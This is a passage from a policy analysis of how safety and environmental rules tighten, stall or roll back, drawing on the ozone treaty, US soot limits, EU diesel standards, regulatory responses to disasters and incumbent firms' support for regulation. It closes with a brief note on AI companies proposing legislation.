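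In London the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. If the money proved inadequate, they could formally say so, which suspended the treaty's compliance procedure until the parties decided what to do. These terms gave poor countries a good reason to join and rich countries a good reason to pay. Britain offered at least $9 million over the first three years, a small sum for a national government. On climate, rich countries promised $100 billion a year in finance by 2020, reached that level two years late, and have never offered to pay all the extra costs.

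**Trade.** The ozone treaty required its parties to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside it from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Under the London amendment, a country that had joined the treaty but had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counted as an outsider for that chemical, so staying out of an amendment could cut it off from most of the world market. The Paris Agreement has no trade measures, although the EU has begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement.

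An adjusted CFC limit was binding under international law on every party to the Montreal Protocol, including those that had not agreed to it, while a climate pledge is a statement of intent.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set binding limits for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target. This suggests that binding force was not what made the difference. Governments are more willing to bind themselves when compliance is cheap, so the ozone treaty may have taken a strong legal form partly because good substitutes were available.

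The ozone treaty's history supports this. Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, came under the same voting rules, trade measures and fund as the treaty's other chemicals. But it was harder to replace, and strawberry and tomato growers lobbied to keep it. The parties set 2005 as the end date for developed countries but allowed exemptions for "critical uses". For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and its strawberry growers kept using the gas until 2016. So even within one treaty, progress was much slower for a chemical without a good substitute. This is only one case, but comparing chemicals under the same treaty is more informative than comparing two treaties that differ in almost everything.

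### US air quality standards: a duty to review

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 requires the EPA to limit common air pollutants to levels that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Congress later told the agency to complete a thorough review of these limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to revise them "as may be appropriate". The EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. An independent committee of scientists advises the agency, and anyone can sue if it misses a deadline.

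The EPA has missed many of its review deadlines. By the end of 2020, nine reviews of the limits on airborne particles had fallen due, and the EPA had completed five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. The first limits listed in EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* covered particles of almost any size. Since 1997 the main concern has been fine particles, or PM2.5, which come mostly from burning fuel and wood. They are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs.

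| Decision | Years since the last one | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 10 | 15 | 65 |
| 2006 | 9 | 15 | 35 |
| 2012 | 6 | 12 | 35 |
| 2020 | 8 | 12 | 35 |
| 2024 | 3 | 9 | 35 |

Lawsuits caused much of this change. The EPA finished its 1997 review because the American Lung Association had sued over a missed deadline and a court had set a new one. In 2006 the agency kept the annual limit at 15, although its science committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court found in 2009 that the EPA had not adequately explained this decision and told the agency to reconsider. States and health groups then sued over the next deadline, and in December 2012 the EPA lowered the limit to 12.

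Industry also sued, and a new limit does little until the litigation ends. The EPA has to designate the areas that violate the limit, and the states then have to write plans to bring those areas into compliance. Companies and states fought the 1997 limits in court until March 2002, and the EPA designated the violating areas only in December 2004, according to a history by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. The next review was well under way by then.

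In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA reviewed the limit and kept it at 12, as a duty to review allows. Under President Biden, it reconsidered the limit. The science committee, with new members, unanimously found 12 inadequate. According to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026), most of the committee favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. The EPA chose 9. EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) estimates that the lower limit will prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. If keeping the old limit in 2020 delayed those benefits by three years, the delay could result in around 14,000 additional premature deaths, using the top of the EPA's range.

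The limit then survived an attempt to roll it back. States and industry groups had challenged it in court, and in 2025 the EPA, again under Trump, asked a federal appeals court to throw out its own rule. The agency argued that it should have considered the cost to businesses (Daly 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*). The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. Kentucky and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have asked the Supreme Court to take the case (*Cert. Petition Chamber v. EPA*).

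The EPA had also not applied the new limit. The agency was supposed to designate the areas that violate the limit by 7 February 2026, but it had designated none by late April, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that a group of states and local governments filed against it. In July a federal court in California gave the agency until 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The stricter limit has been law since 2024, but nearly three years later the EPA has not officially identified where the air violates it.

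The June ruling may also make it easier to tighten or loosen limits in future. The court rejected the challengers' argument that the EPA could not revise a limit between the five-yearly reviews without another thorough review. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) points out that this lets the agency act faster on new science. But a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) notes that the present EPA wanted to reconsider the 2024 limit, and it can now use the same shorter process to do so. The agency would still have to propose a new rule, take comments and defend the change in court.

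The annual limit on fine particles has fallen by 40 percent since 1997, and average concentrations have fallen by roughly as much since 2000. Much of this drop in concentrations came from separate rules on power stations and engines and from the closure of coal plants, although states often adopted such measures to meet the particle limits.

A review date alone does not explain this record. The Clean Water Act required the EPA to revise its industry standards at least once a year "if appropriate", but Blais and Wagner found that the agency left most of them unchanged. Those standards get almost none of the attention that the particle limit gets. An official committee of scientists reports publicly on whether the particle limit is adequate, health groups have the money and motive to sue, and newspapers cover the result.

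### European car standards: stricter limits, dirtier roads

The European Union has tightened its limits on car exhaust about every four or five years since 1992, often setting later limits well in advance. A 2007 law set both the Euro 5 limits for 2009 and the Euro 6 limits for 2014, so Euro 6 took effect without another political fight.

The table gives the limits for diesel cars in grams per kilometre. The dates are for newly approved models, and cars already on sale had at least another year to comply. The last column gives approximate averages from road measurements by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

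| Standard | From | Particle limit | Nitrogen oxide limit | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 1 | 1992 | 0.14 | no separate limit | |
| Euro 2 | 1996 | 0.08 | no separate limit | |
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | about 1.0 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.025 | 0.25 | about 0.8 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.005 | 0.18 | about 0.8 |
| Euro 6, before road testing | 2014 | 0.005 | 0.08 | about 0.6 |

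On paper, the Euro limits for diesel emissions are one of the steadiest examples of tightening. The particle limit fell by 96 percent, and the nitrogen oxide limit by 84 percent between Euro 3 and Euro 6. But nitrogen oxide emissions on the road fell by only about 40 percent. A Euro 3 diesel emitted about twice its limit, and an early Euro 6 diesel about seven times its limit.

The gap arose because, until 2017, the EU measured emissions only in a laboratory, where cars ran on rollers through a 20-minute routine of gentle acceleration at an average speed of about 34 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers knew the exact routine and designed their engines to pass it. Some, most famously Volkswagen, also used illegal software that detected the test. But many cars without such software still exceeded the limit on the road, because their emission controls worked well only in conditions close to the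 laboratory's.

To meet the Euro 5 limit on particles, manufacturers had to fit a filter that traps soot, and the filter keeps working outside the laboratory. But the systems that reduce nitrogen oxides are easier to turn down. Running them at full strength can use more fuel or more of a cleaning fluid that the driver has to refill, so manufacturers had a reason to turn them down outside tests.

The 2007 EU law required the European Commission to keep the tests under review and to change them if they no longer reflected emissions on real roads, but it set no deadline for doing so. In 2011 the Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars were emitting two to four times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road. The Commission set up a working group that year, but road testing became a condition of approval only in September 2017, and at first only for new models. The weak test fits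 the definition of entrenchment for those six years, even though the limit itself was getting stricter.

In a road test, the car carries portable measuring equipment through a mix of city, country and motorway driving. Governments initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in this test, or 0.168 grams per kilometre instead of 0.08. This was weaker than the Euro 6 standard on paper, as environmental groups and several cities objected, but much stricter in practice, because early Euro 6 diesels had been emitting about 0.6 grams. The EU later reduced the multiple to 1.5 and then, for models approved from September 2023, to 1.1. Diesel cars approved under the road test emit a small fraction of the nitrogen oxides that Euro 5 cars did.

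A long run of tightening can also stop, as it did for car exhaust limits at the next stage, Euro 7. In 2022 the Commission proposed lowering the nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars to 0.06 grams per kilometre. Carmakers argued that they needed to spend the money on electric vehicles instead, and several governments agreed. The final law, from 2024, keeps the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars and adds new requirements elsewhere, including the first limits on particles from brakes.

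## Disasters as triggers for stricter rules

EU governments agreed on limits for the diesel road test only after American regulators announced, on 18 September 2015, that Volkswagen had used software to cheat on emission tests. The governments reached their agreement less than six weeks later. Officials had known since 2011 how dirty diesel cars were on the road, but the scandal made delay much harder to defend.

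An incident shock is an accident or crisis that suddenly raises political demand for stricter rules. Most of the famous ones killed many people, but a scandal or near miss can have the same effect, and some of the AI incidents of 2026 may qualify. Many safety rules were adopted after deadly accidents, which is why people in aviation and other dangerous industries say the rules are "written in blood". But plenty of disasters have changed no rules, and some rules that followed disasters did not last.

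### Why a disaster can succeed where evidence failed

The political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that policy changes when people are paying attention to a problem, a worked-out proposal is available, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. The window usually closes within months, but it takes years to write a good proposal, estimate its cost and find allies for it. Advocates therefore prepare their proposal in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

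Bills to make shipowners pay more for oil spills had been stuck in Congress for about 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for whatever draws attention to a problem, including a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. Birkland considers that too broad and limits the term to sudden, unpredictable events. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, he gives three reasons why such events help people who want change. The industry doesn't have time to hire experts and prepare a reply, as it does when evidence builds up slowly. Attention also tends to make people judge the existing policy more harshly, and it brings in new supporters. Blais and Wagner found roughly the reverse situation with pollution standards, where the firms knew the equipment better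 than the agency did and nobody else was paying attention.

### Disasters that changed little

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, Congress discussed how to prevent damage, because a community of engineers and seismologists had proposals ready and promoted them at hearings. After hurricanes, no comparable group promoted proposals, and Congress mostly discussed relief money.

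A disaster may not lead to stricter rules even when an organised group has a proposal ready. In February 2008, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, had counted 119 deaths from dust explosions between 1980 and 2005 and had asked OSHA in 2006 to write a standard. Fire-safety engineers had published voluntary standards that OSHA could have adapted. The House of Representatives passed a bill ordering OSHA to act, but the Senate did not. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. Proving that a standard was feasible in every industry that produces dust was no easier after the explosion, and by the time OSHA had gathered the evidence, few politicians were still asking for a standard.

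Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces crisis-driven regulation to the mining and railway accidents of the nineteenth century. The broadest comparison is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book about oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener. *Policy Shock* found that responses vary widely, from tighter standards and reorganised agencies to cosmetic changes that hide inaction. The same accident can also lead to different policies in different countries, as when Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima and France strengthened its own, so the size of a disaster is a poor predictor of how governments will respond.

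### Two drug disasters

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste and smell but not its safety, and the law didn't require safety testing. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

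A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, Congress passed it as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had added this requirement to the bill only after the disaster. The requirement had two weaknesses. It exempted drugs already on sale, and it let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected.

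A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, perhaps 40 percent of whom died around the time of birth. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application to sell the drug incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. But the American company had given pills to more than 1,000 doctors as an "investigation", and at least 17 American babies were born with defects.

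Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. By June 1962 his bill had lost most of its force in committee. In July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page, and in October Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill, though without Kefauver's measures on prices. A company now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and could not sell it until the FDA had explicitly approved it.

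The 1962 law also applied to drugs that were already on sale. The FDA had to review the effectiveness of every drug it had cleared since 1938, and starting in 1966 it did this with panels from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective for their claimed uses and 1,051, almost a third of those it had judged, ineffective. The review shows that lawmakers can raise requirements for existing products as well as new ones, which they failed to do for medical devices and industrial chemicals in 1976. But the review took more than two decades, and the FDA sped up only after a court gave it a schedule in 1972. Drugs from before 1938 could still be exempt from the effectiveness requirement if their labels had not changed.

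Critics think the 1962 law went too far. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining ones noticeably better. But the number had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries without such a law, so the law probably explains only part of the drop.

### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the British North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a written permit system to prevent this mistake, but workers had stopped following it properly. A government inspector had visited weeks earlier and noticed little wrong.

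A public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The government accepted all of them and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Regulations that took effect in 1993 required a safety case for every installation, including those already operating. From late 1995, no installation could operate unless the regulator had accepted its case.

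Cullen could draw on an existing method. Britain had required something similar from hazardous factories on land since 1984, after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Piper Alpha therefore supports Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready. It is weaker support for starting with a lenient safety-case requirement, because the offshore version replaced detailed equipment rules rather than a weaker safety case, and from the beginning it gave the regulator power to refuse a safety case. No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since, though such accidents were also rare before 1988.

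On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas burst up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well, failed, and oil leaked for 87 days. Part of the American response had been drafted before the disaster.

The oil industry had published a voluntary guide to safety management in 1993, and in 2009 the regulator had proposed making parts of it compulsory. In October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, it made the whole guide compulsory. That month it also issued a first set of new requirements for well casing, cementing and blowout preventers. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which the government created after the disaster, didn't finish a more comprehensive rule on wells and blowout preventers until April 2016. A presidential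 commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case, but the United States didn't adopt it, and Congress passed no major law on offshore safety.

*BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline by Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program (EELP), follows the 2016 rule through three administrations. BSEE began reviewing the rule in 2017, reportedly granted 1,700 waivers, and loosened it in May 2019. In 2022, the Interior Department proposed to revise some of the provisions it had weakened or removed, and BSEE finalized the changes in August 2023. In February 2026, BSEE proposed loosening the rule again. Operators would have 120 days, up from 90, to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would no longer have to send BSEE the qualifications of the independent experts who check their work. The department has also proposed relaxing a 2016 rule on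 exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including its requirements for relief rigs, according to Ocean News' *Department of the Interior Proposes Updates to Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*.

These reversals are smaller than they sound. BSEE (2026) describes the latest proposal as a clarification of reporting and record-keeping, which is generous but plausible. When the Biden administration revised the 2019 version, it acknowledged that many of that version's provisions helped keep drilling safe. Much of the 2016 tightening remains in the rule's text, and the dispute has been over the rest. The waivers are more worrying because they can weaken a rule without changing its text.

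### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner's certification basis is the list of safety requirements it has to meet. A manufacturer that changes an existing model can keep some of the old requirements. This saves money and often makes sense, because a design with decades of service is well understood. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved Boeing's 737 in 1967. It repeatedly let Boeing keep older cockpit standards for later versions, on the grounds that the aircraft had proved largely safe, according to The Columbian's *Congress clears FAA to certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 unchanged*.

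The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, had larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself, based on readings from a single sensor. False readings from that sensor preceded two crashes that killed 346 people in total. Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 (times from the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

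An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not adequately briefed the FAA about the software, and that the FAA's requirements had not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft (Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019)). The faulty software was new, so the inherited requirements were not the main cause of the crashes. They probably made things worse, because the old cockpit did not help pilots decide which of many alarms to handle first.

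Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Parts of it addressed the causes closely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a software failure within seconds, and had promised its biggest customer a discount if the MAX turned out to need more pilot training. Under the new law, manufacturers must use realistic assumptions about reaction times once the FAA has written the necessary regulations, and they may not offer customers financial incentives over training before the FAA has set the requirements. (Both provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*.)

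The act also barred the FAA from approving any airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system sorted warnings by urgency and helped the crew decide what to do. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still waiting for approval as the deadline approached. Boeing lobbied for relief and hinted that it might cancel both. Two days after the deadline, a spending law lifted the requirement for any aircraft whose maker had applied for approval before the 2020 act.

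In exchange, Congress required Boeing to pay for two improvements on every MAX: a calculated third reading to check the two physical sensors, and a switch to silence false stall warnings like those that distracted the pilots on both flights. This was less of a concession than it looked, because Canadian and European regulators had already said they would require both, according to The Columbian. Boeing also reasonably argued that pilots who fly several versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits match. But that argument applies to every future version too, so it would justify keeping the old system for as long as Boeing makes the 737.

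The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), which set the deadlines for the improvements. New MAX aircraft must have them from October 2027 and existing ones from October 2029, eleven years after the first crash.

### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders. That August, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety.

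The main result was a set of amendments to the EPA's Risk Management Program, which covers about 12,000 facilities. The EPA published them on 13 January 2017, a week before Obama left office. After an accident, a facility would have to look for root causes and hire an outside auditor. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills would have to consider safer technologies. The rules have changed direction with each administration since:

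| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The EPA publishes the new requirements |
| December 2019 | It rescinds most of the accident-prevention requirements |
| March 2024 | It restores many of them and adds others |
| March 2025 | It announces that it is reconsidering the 2024 rule |
| February 2026 | It proposes to rescind or weaken much of the 2024 rule |

According to the EPA, most of the key provisions of the 2017 rule never took effect. The 2024 rule gave facilities until May 2027 to comply with most of its main requirements. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the rollback as a proposal in late September 2026. *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (Minovi, 2026) compares the repeated rule changes to a never-ending game of ping pong. If the EPA completes the rollback before May 2027,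 most facilities will never have had to follow the most important requirements prompted by the explosion.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) argues that no specific data show that some of these requirements have reduced accidents or would do so. This argument is weak because a requirement that has never applied nationally can't have produced national data. The cost argument is better, since the EPA estimates that the proposal would save about $240 million a year, mostly by ending the duty to adopt safer technologies. Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) notes that existing facilities would no longer have to analyse such technologies either.

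Earthjustice, which opposes the rollback, counts 113 deaths and $6.74 billion of property damage at covered facilities since 2004, or roughly 5 deaths and $320 million a year over about 21 years. If each death counts as a $12 million loss, the total is around $385 million a year, and the requirements would have to prevent more than 60 percent of it to justify their cost. Counting the 20,150 people who were injured or sought treatment would lower that percentage, and so would a single accident like the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. As with nuclear plants, whether the requirements are worth their cost depends mostly on how likely one thinks a very large accident is.

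### Whether rules are "written in blood"

Tracing existing rules to their origins turns up many disasters, but this is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is to lead to new rules. Suppose 100 serious accidents lead to 10 new rules, and 10 more rules come about in other ways. Half of all the rules then follow an accident, yet each accident has only a one in ten chance of producing a rule. Nobody has counted the real numbers across industries. The sugar refinery explosion is much less famous than the sulfanilamide disaster, partly because it led to no law. Rules can also tighten without a disaster, as the French reactor reviews and the American limit on fine particles did.

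Rules that follow a disaster may also miss its cause. The 1962 law did close the gap in the approval process that thalidomide had exposed, but its most important provision, the requirement to prove effectiveness, came from Kefauver's older campaign. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked well as a sedative. The mismatch was worse at West, where the EPA's program covered the depot because it stored ammonia but did not list ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded. The Chemical Safety Board asked the EPA to add it, but neither the 2017 nor the 2024 rule did. Federal investigators also concluded in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately, which gave the industry an argument for reopening the 2017 rule.

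A ready-made proposal makes this kind of mismatch more likely, because people wrote it to solve a different problem. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, advocates from outside emergency management succeeded in presenting their own proposals as responses to the storm. A mismatch isn't always bad. The effectiveness requirement has probably done more good than a narrow ban on sedatives for pregnant women would have.

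The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention fades once people get bored or realise what a solution would cost. The table compares how long each main change took and what happened to it.

| Disaster | Deaths | Main change | Time to change | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 | Proof of safety before sale | 8 months | Stricter since 1962 |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in Germany in 1961 | Thousands of babies | Proof of effectiveness | 11 months | Still in force |
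| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 167 | Accepted safety case | Almost 5 years | Still in force |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | Comprehensive rule for wells and blowout preventers | 6 years | Loosened, partly restored, loosening proposed |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Modern cockpit alerts | 21 months after the second crash | Waived for the MAX |
| West, 2013 | 15 | Audits, root-cause analysis, safer technology | 3 years 9 months | Mostly rescinded, restored, rollback proposed |

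The two changes in the table that came within a year have lasted, while the two slow American rules have not been stable. But speed may matter less than legal form. The drug requirements are acts of Congress, while the well and chemical rules are regulations that a new administration can rewrite. Piper Alpha's rules were also slow regulations, but they have survived several changes of government in Britain, where a respected inquiry had made the case for them and the main parties did not fight over them. We can't tell from six hand-picked cases which of these explanations is right.

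The 737 MAX waiver shows that safety requirements set by an act of Congress can also be relaxed. In December 2022, relatives of the crash victims were still campaigning against any relief for Boeing. The company, both of its main unions and the pilots' union at Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 234 of the MAX 7, supported it. Congressional leaders put the waiver into a $1.7 trillion spending bill that members had to accept or reject as a whole, with a government shutdown as the alternative.

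## Why established firms sometimes support stricter rules

Boeing lobbied to escape a stricter rule, but Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, spent years lobbying for a law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. In November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also asked for limits on their own industry. A company may sincerely believe that a rule is needed, but it can also profit from a rule that raises its costs if the rule hurts its rivals more.

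### How a costly rule can be profitable

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They often prefer controlling who can enter the market to receiving a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was the American airline regulator, which had not let in any new major carriers since 1938. "Usually" is too strong, and a later critique in ProMarket says Stigler overclaims.

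In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. Baptists support Sunday bar closings on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down competitors. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the government, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly ones.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They modelled a large firm that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. If the rule doesn't change demand, the large firm gains when:

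ΔC < ΔM / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × r))

- ΔC is the increase in the large firm's average cost.
- ΔM is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.
- s is the large firm's market share.
- e measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises.
- r measures how strongly the small firms expand when the price rises.

The right-hand side is how much the price can rise without the large firm losing sales. Suppose the large firm has 60 percent of the market, e is 0.5 and r is 1. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' costs then lets the price rise by $4.44, and the large firm gains if its own cost rises by less than that. If it has 90 percent of the market, the price can rise by only $1.67, because the small firms have less output to cut.

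Safety rules often impose a fixed cost, such as a testing laboratory, that doesn't depend on how much a firm sells. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier theory mostly dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't make a surviving rival charge more, so it helps a large firm mainly by driving rivals out or keeping new ones from entering.

In a hypothetical market, a large firm sells 800,000 units a year and a small one sells 200,000. Both earn $10 a unit. If the small firm closes, the large one takes over its customers and raises the price by $3 without losing any buyers.

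| Yearly cost of the rule to each firm | Small firm's profit | Large firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $8 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| $3 million | Closes | $10 million |
| $5 million | Closes | $8 million |
| $7 million | Closes | $6 million |

The large firm opposes the $1 million rule because it would add costs without driving out any competitor. It supports the $3 million rule, which costs the large firm $3.75 a unit but drives out the small firm by costing it $15 a unit. Once the small firm has left the market, tightening the rule further only reduces the large firm's profit, unless the stricter rule keeps out a new competitor.

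The incentive is stronger if the large firm already runs the laboratory voluntarily, because the $3 million rule then costs it nothing extra. We would expect such firms to push for rules up to the level of what they already do, and to oppose both stricter rules and repeal. People who want to start with a weak rule and tighten it later may therefore find that firms that supported the first rule oppose the stricter one.

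### Cotton dust

In 1978, OSHA tightened its limit for textile mills on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick (1982) found that textile companies' share prices rose more than the wider market would explain around the time the rule was developed. Investors apparently expected the rule to raise textile prices by more than the average company's costs.

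The finding has not held up well. *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) examined the main events in the rule's history and did not confirm the gain. The method is also fragile because investors often anticipate a rule months before it is officially announced. The industry's trade association also fought the rule up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1981. A trade association may speak for its weaker members, but its opposition is still surprising if the industry expected to profit.

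OSHA's cotton dust rule put pressure on the mills with the oldest equipment. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard* says the rule closed some of them, though foreign competition would probably have closed them anyway. Viscusi's *Cotton dust regulation* found that workers' health improved as expected and that the rule cost much less than predicted, though still more than Viscusi thought the benefits were worth. The case is therefore weak evidence that firms sought a rule for profit.

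### DuPont and CFCs

DuPont fought limits on CFCs for years after scientists first linked them to ozone loss in 1974. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, it announced its support for international limits.

*There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont had a business reason to support limits on CFCs. They had become a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2 percent of the company's revenue, while substitutes would sell for several times as much. The United States had also banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but European companies still sold CFCs for that use. American producers feared that Congress would restrict them further while their competitors kept selling, so a treaty suited them better than another national law.

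But the timing of DuPont's next move suggests that it was responding to new scientific evidence. On 4 March 1988 its chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not justify it. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. Its substitutes can't have improved much in those twenty days. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), also disputes the popular story that DuPont secretly had substitutes ready.

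Both explanations are probably partly right. The panel's report changed DuPont's mind, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the change affordable. As the theory predicts, DuPont then invested in HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and argued for keeping them in use for decades. But it had also accepted the end of a product it was still selling, so the prediction should be revised slightly to say that firms will support rules as strict as they expect to be able to meet before their rivals can.

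### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The tobacco case fits the theory best. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power to regulate cigarettes. Public health groups campaigned for it, as did Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the country. Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, which opponents nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Limits on advertising make it harder for rivals to win customers from the leading brand.

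The law let cigarettes that were on sale on 15 February 2007 stay on the market without review. A later product needs either a full FDA review or a finding that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, the test that Congress had used for medical devices. In 2016 the FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes. These were almost unknown in the United States in early 2007, so nearly all of them needed the full review. By July 2025 the agency had received applications for millions of e-cigarette products and authorised 39. E-cigarettes are almost certainly less dangerous than the cigarettes that the law exempts from review.

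Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, opposed further restrictions. It fought the menthol cigarette ban that the FDA proposed in 2022 and the government withdrew in January 2025, and it has also opposed a cap on nicotine.

The behaviour of Altria's rivals is better evidence of its motives than its own resistance to stricter rules. Almost any company will resist a rule that goes beyond its present practice, whatever its reasons for supporting the first version. But if it supported that version to hurt its competitors, they should object, as Reynolds and Lorillard did.

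The law benefited Philip Morris, but it also banned most flavoured cigarettes and misleading labels such as "light", and it gave the FDA the power to propose the menthol ban.

### What the AI companies asked for

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Under the proposal, the government could block the training of a model as well as its release.

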